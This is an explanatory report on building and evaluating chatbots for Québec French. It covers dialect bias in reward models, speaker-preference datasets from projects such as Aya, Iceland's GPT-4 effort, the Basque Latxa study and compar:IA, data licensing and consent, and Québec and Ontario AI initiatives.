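Yang changed only the wording of the prompt, while Mire and colleagues also changed the answers. Training depends mainly on which of several answers to the same prompt scores highest. If a reward model takes half a point off every answer to an AAE prompt, the order of the answers stays the same and the chatbot learns much the same thing. A preference for one wording of an answer over another does more harm because it can change that order, so the 2025 results from Mire and colleagues are still more relevant.

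Neither study covers French. A Québec developer could check a reward model with 200 pairs of answers that differ only in regional wording. If the reward model scores the wording of France higher in 130 pairs and Quebecers prefer it in 50, the developer shouldn't use it to train the chatbot's style, though it might still be good at spotting false statements. The developer could also finish with direct preference optimisation on pairs that Quebecers have judged. With either method, the tests of Québec wording need repeating after this stage, since a model that passed them earlier can now fail.

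### What the projects did with their data

It is easy to mistake a large collection of data for a better model.

| Project | What speakers supplied | Did it train a model? |
|---|---|---|
| *Aya Model* | 204,000 prompts with answers | Yes, 199,500 of the pairs |
| OpenAI (Iceland) | Choices among four answers | This was the purpose |
| Sainz and colleagues (Basque) | 12,890 preferences | No, they served to compare models |
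| Termignon and colleagues (France) | Over 250,000 votes | The project reports no improved model |

*Aya Model* counts 2,997 participants in 110 countries, while the data card in *Aya Dataset* (2024) credits 2,007 contributors for the larger Aya Collection, which adds translations and existing datasets reformatted as instructions. That collection has about 514 million items, or roughly 2,500 for every pair that a speaker wrote or edited. The speakers' pairs were used to train a model, unlike the Basque preferences. But an average of some 3,100 pairs per language is little training data, and the number of pairs doesn't measure what speakers of any one language gained.

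The Icelandic project started from specific errors, such as ChatGPT giving Donald Duck the same name in Icelandic as in English. GPT-4 correctly called him Andrés Önd, but it still made grammatical errors, wrote translationese and got cultural facts wrong. Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, the head of the language technology company Miðeind, assembled 40 volunteers to train it. Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs later drew on lessons from this work to propose a playbook for other small languages in *The Icelandic Approach* (2024). The proposal suggests that the people involved thought the collaboration worth repeating, but it doesn't measure the quality of GPT-4's Icelandic.

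The Basque study used speakers' judgments to choose between training methods. The team had trained 17 versions of a small Llama model on different combinations of Basque text and machine-generated instructions. Both the speakers' votes and standard tests showed that Basque text was essential. But adding instructions to the versions built on Llama's chat model raised their ratings from speakers by nearly 100 points and barely changed their test scores, so a team without human judges might have left the instructions out. Overall, the models' average scores on Basque tests still had a correlation above 0.8 with the speakers' ranking, and the agreement was especially strong for several tests that people had written in Basque. Scores on the Spanish versions of the tests were, on average, unrelated to Basque speakers' preferences.

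Sainz and colleagues released the preferences so that others could train on them, but did not train on them themselves. Basque speakers' votes helped show which models had improved, but did not cause the improvement. The later Latxa 3 service had more than 4,000 registered users in November 2026.

compar:IA has certainly reached people, with more than 300,000 visitors by February 2026. What happened to its data afterwards is harder to trace. Termignon and colleagues surveyed those who had requested access, and of the 25 who replied, 32% said they used it mostly to train models. That is eight people, and the survey doesn't show whether their models improved. The software is easier to reuse, because it is open source and the team is already adapting the site to other European languages, beginning with Danish. It aims for tens of thousands of votes in each. A Québec edition would need one extra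 question, about where the voter lives.

The Catalan government's AINA project, run with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, has asked the public to record and check sentences for Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of speech. The centre has also released open language models that handle Catalan. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media asked people to read sentences aloud in 2018 and gathered more than 300 hours of speech in about ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for Māori, partly to transcribe its own archive. The community supplied the data, built the tool and had a use for it from the start, which may be why the effort led so directly to a working tool. A Québec chatbot would need a different kind of contribution, because recordings don't show which of two written answers a person prefers.

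Like Iceland, the Welsh Government has partnered with OpenAI. In *Welsh Government Partners with OpenAI to improve Welsh language ChatGPT*, McKay reports that the partnership is meant to improve ChatGPT for Wales' 874,700 Welsh speakers, as part of a plan to reach a million speakers by 2050. Judging whether it succeeds would require Welsh speakers to compare answers from before and after the collaboration without being told which were which.

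### Consent and licences

Users of compar:IA must first tick a box agreeing that others may reuse the data. The site publishes the conversations, except for the 5% or so in which a program detects personal information. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that this makes people reluctant to ask about their work or anything confidential. The woman in Montréal would be unwise to paste in a letter to her employer, yet local rules and the right tone matter a great deal in such letters, so a public arena will tend to miss some of the most useful cases. Termignon and colleagues suggest separate arenas for professional uses, with a controlled group of participants, explicit consent and stricter access.

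Consent to publish also differs from consent to train. A person might be happy to help a university test models but object to improving a company's product for free. She should be able to agree to one without the other, and should know that deleting her vote later won't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

A dataset's licence determines how others may use it. The Aya Collection's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. The French government licence for compar:IA is also open, but reusers may analyse but not train on answers from proprietary models and some open ones. Each preference compares two answers, so one restricted answer makes the whole comparison unusable for training. In February 2026, 29 of the site's 104 models were proprietary. If the site drew two models at random from that list, only 52% of pairs would contain no proprietary model, and the restrictions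 on some open models would lower that share further. A project that wants to train on the votes it collects should therefore compare only models whose licences allow training on their answers.

Te Hiku Media chose a more restrictive arrangement. It wrote its own *Kaitiakitanga* licence, named after a Māori word for guardianship, under which it looks after the data on behalf of the people who gave it. Others have to ask permission to use the data, and their use has to benefit Māori. Chang cites earlier research warning that language technology can repeat colonial relationships if people treat a language as a resource to extract. Chang argues that communities need real authority over design and correction, not just a role supplying data or checking a finished product. Chang also predicts that developers will find and fix more cultural errors when the community has this authority, which is plausible,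 but the paper doesn't test it.

Most Quebecers who use generative AI use ChatGPT, so a strict licence that keeps OpenAI from using the data also keeps the benefits from them. For Québec French, which has millions of speakers and the support of a provincial government, open data would probably do more good than harm if the contributors have agreed to it. The case for community control is stronger for Québec's Indigenous languages, which have far fewer speakers and for which the provincial government is an outsider. A project that covers both Québec French and Indigenous languages shouldn't assume that one licence suits both.

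### Commercial, adapted or locally built

The best commercial models already understand Québec expressions well and take little preparation to use, but the customer doesn't control them. BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research* (2026) reports that the Canadian government gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early June 2026. The United States then barred foreign access to the model, and later lifted the restrictions. A ministry that had built a public service on the model might have had to replace it at short notice. A Canadian supplier would reduce that risk, but BetaKit counts only one Canadian developer of frontier models, Cohere.

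An organisation that adapts an open model can keep a copy and go on running it whatever the original developer does. In the Basque ratings, such a model came close to the commercial ones of its time. An adapted model also inherits some of the original's safety training. The Basque model that Sainz and colleagues built from the chat version of the small Llama gave unsafe answers to 24% of dangerous requests in Basque, compared with 44% for the one built from the version without chat training. The unmodified chat model gave unsafe answers to only 8%, but mainly because it understood Basque too poorly to answer coherently. A team that improves a model's grasp of a language should therefore repeat the safety tests in that language.

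Building a model from scratch gives a community the most say over what goes into it. But the 86.57 million tokens that Khan and colleagues collected are far too few to train one, so the model would still depend on France and the English-speaking world for most of its text.

The choice doesn't have to be permanent. Developers replace their models every few months, while a good set of test questions and speakers' judgments lasts much longer and works with any model. If Québec can't afford everything, it should pay for the questions and judgments before it pays for a model.

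### Québec's projects

Researchers at Université Laval want to go beyond testing and create a language model "made in Québec". Richard Khoury, who worked on most of the Québec tests, was the guest on a podcast about this in October 2026, I.A. Café's *Épisode 141*. The episode covered the model's design, its cost and what counts as Québec French. That definition will shape the model as much as the budget does, because it determines whose writing goes in and whose judgments count.

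Université Laval (2026) announced in July that Anthropic was giving its Institute for Intelligence and Data over C$1 million (US$730,000) in credits for Claude models. The credits will support research on how well models handle Québec French and Indigenous languages, including the values the models convey. According to Anthropic's announcement, reprinted in the University of Saskatchewan's *USask to receive funding to advance Canadian AI research*, the gift is part of a C$10 million commitment to Canadian research, with eight institutions named so far.

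Researchers can use credits to run thousands of test questions through Claude, but not to pay Quebecers to judge the answers. They may also be unable to train a Québec model on Claude's answers if the terms resemble the ones that restrict compar:IA's data.

I.A. Café also asked how a project for digital independence can take money from American AI companies without contradicting itself. Anthropic told BetaKit that it won't control the direction of the research or its findings. If it keeps that promise, that addresses the worry about influence but not dependence, because a laboratory that builds its methods around Claude will need more credits when the current ones run out. How serious this is depends on how the researchers use Claude. They need access to Claude to test its Québec French, but if they relied on it to decide which of a Québec model's answers were good, that model would be learning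 an American company's idea of good Québec French.

In June 2026, a committee advising the Québec government on French-language culture online called for a provincial strategy on AI, as L'Écho de Laval reported in *Culture*. Québec had already passed a law to make French-language culture easier to find on digital platforms, but hadn't yet set the quotas that would put it into effect. Véronique Guèvremont, a law professor on the committee, worries that French-language works get too little visibility in chatbots. The language tests don't measure this. A chatbot could write perfect Québec French and still recommend only American films, so a strategy would need separate tests for language and visibility.

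In August, Université Laval (2026) announced an agreement with Québec's Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology to build a "secure and sovereign" test bed for AI in public services. The government is providing C$2.1 million over two years and may add C$1 million for a third. Teams from the public service and the university will use the test bed to try out practical uses of AI. The stated aims are efficiency, better digital services and digital sovereignty. It is too early for results. The test bed would also be a good place to find out whether a government chatbot understands people who write the way they talk, since researchers there, unlike those at compar:IA, could use realistic requests without publishing them.

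### French speakers in Ontario

A model for Québec wouldn't necessarily suit French speakers in the rest of Canada. On 12 November 2026, experts met at the Université de l'Ontario français in Toronto to discuss what AI could do for Ontario's francophones. Laviolle (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*, reports hopes for better access to public services in French and fears that a technology dominated by English will leave out minority communities.

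Québec could become another dominant neighbour for Ontario's francophones. If a developer treats all Canadian French as Québec French, a tenant in Sudbury who asks in French about a deposit may get Québec's rule instead of Ontario's, even though she would have got the right answer in English. Ontario's francophones also have their own ways of speaking, and Québec raters would outnumber them in any shared pool, just as raters in France outnumber Quebecers. Recording each rater's province would let a developer check whether the two groups want different answers, and including some questions about Ontario would show whether the model wrongly defaults to Québec.
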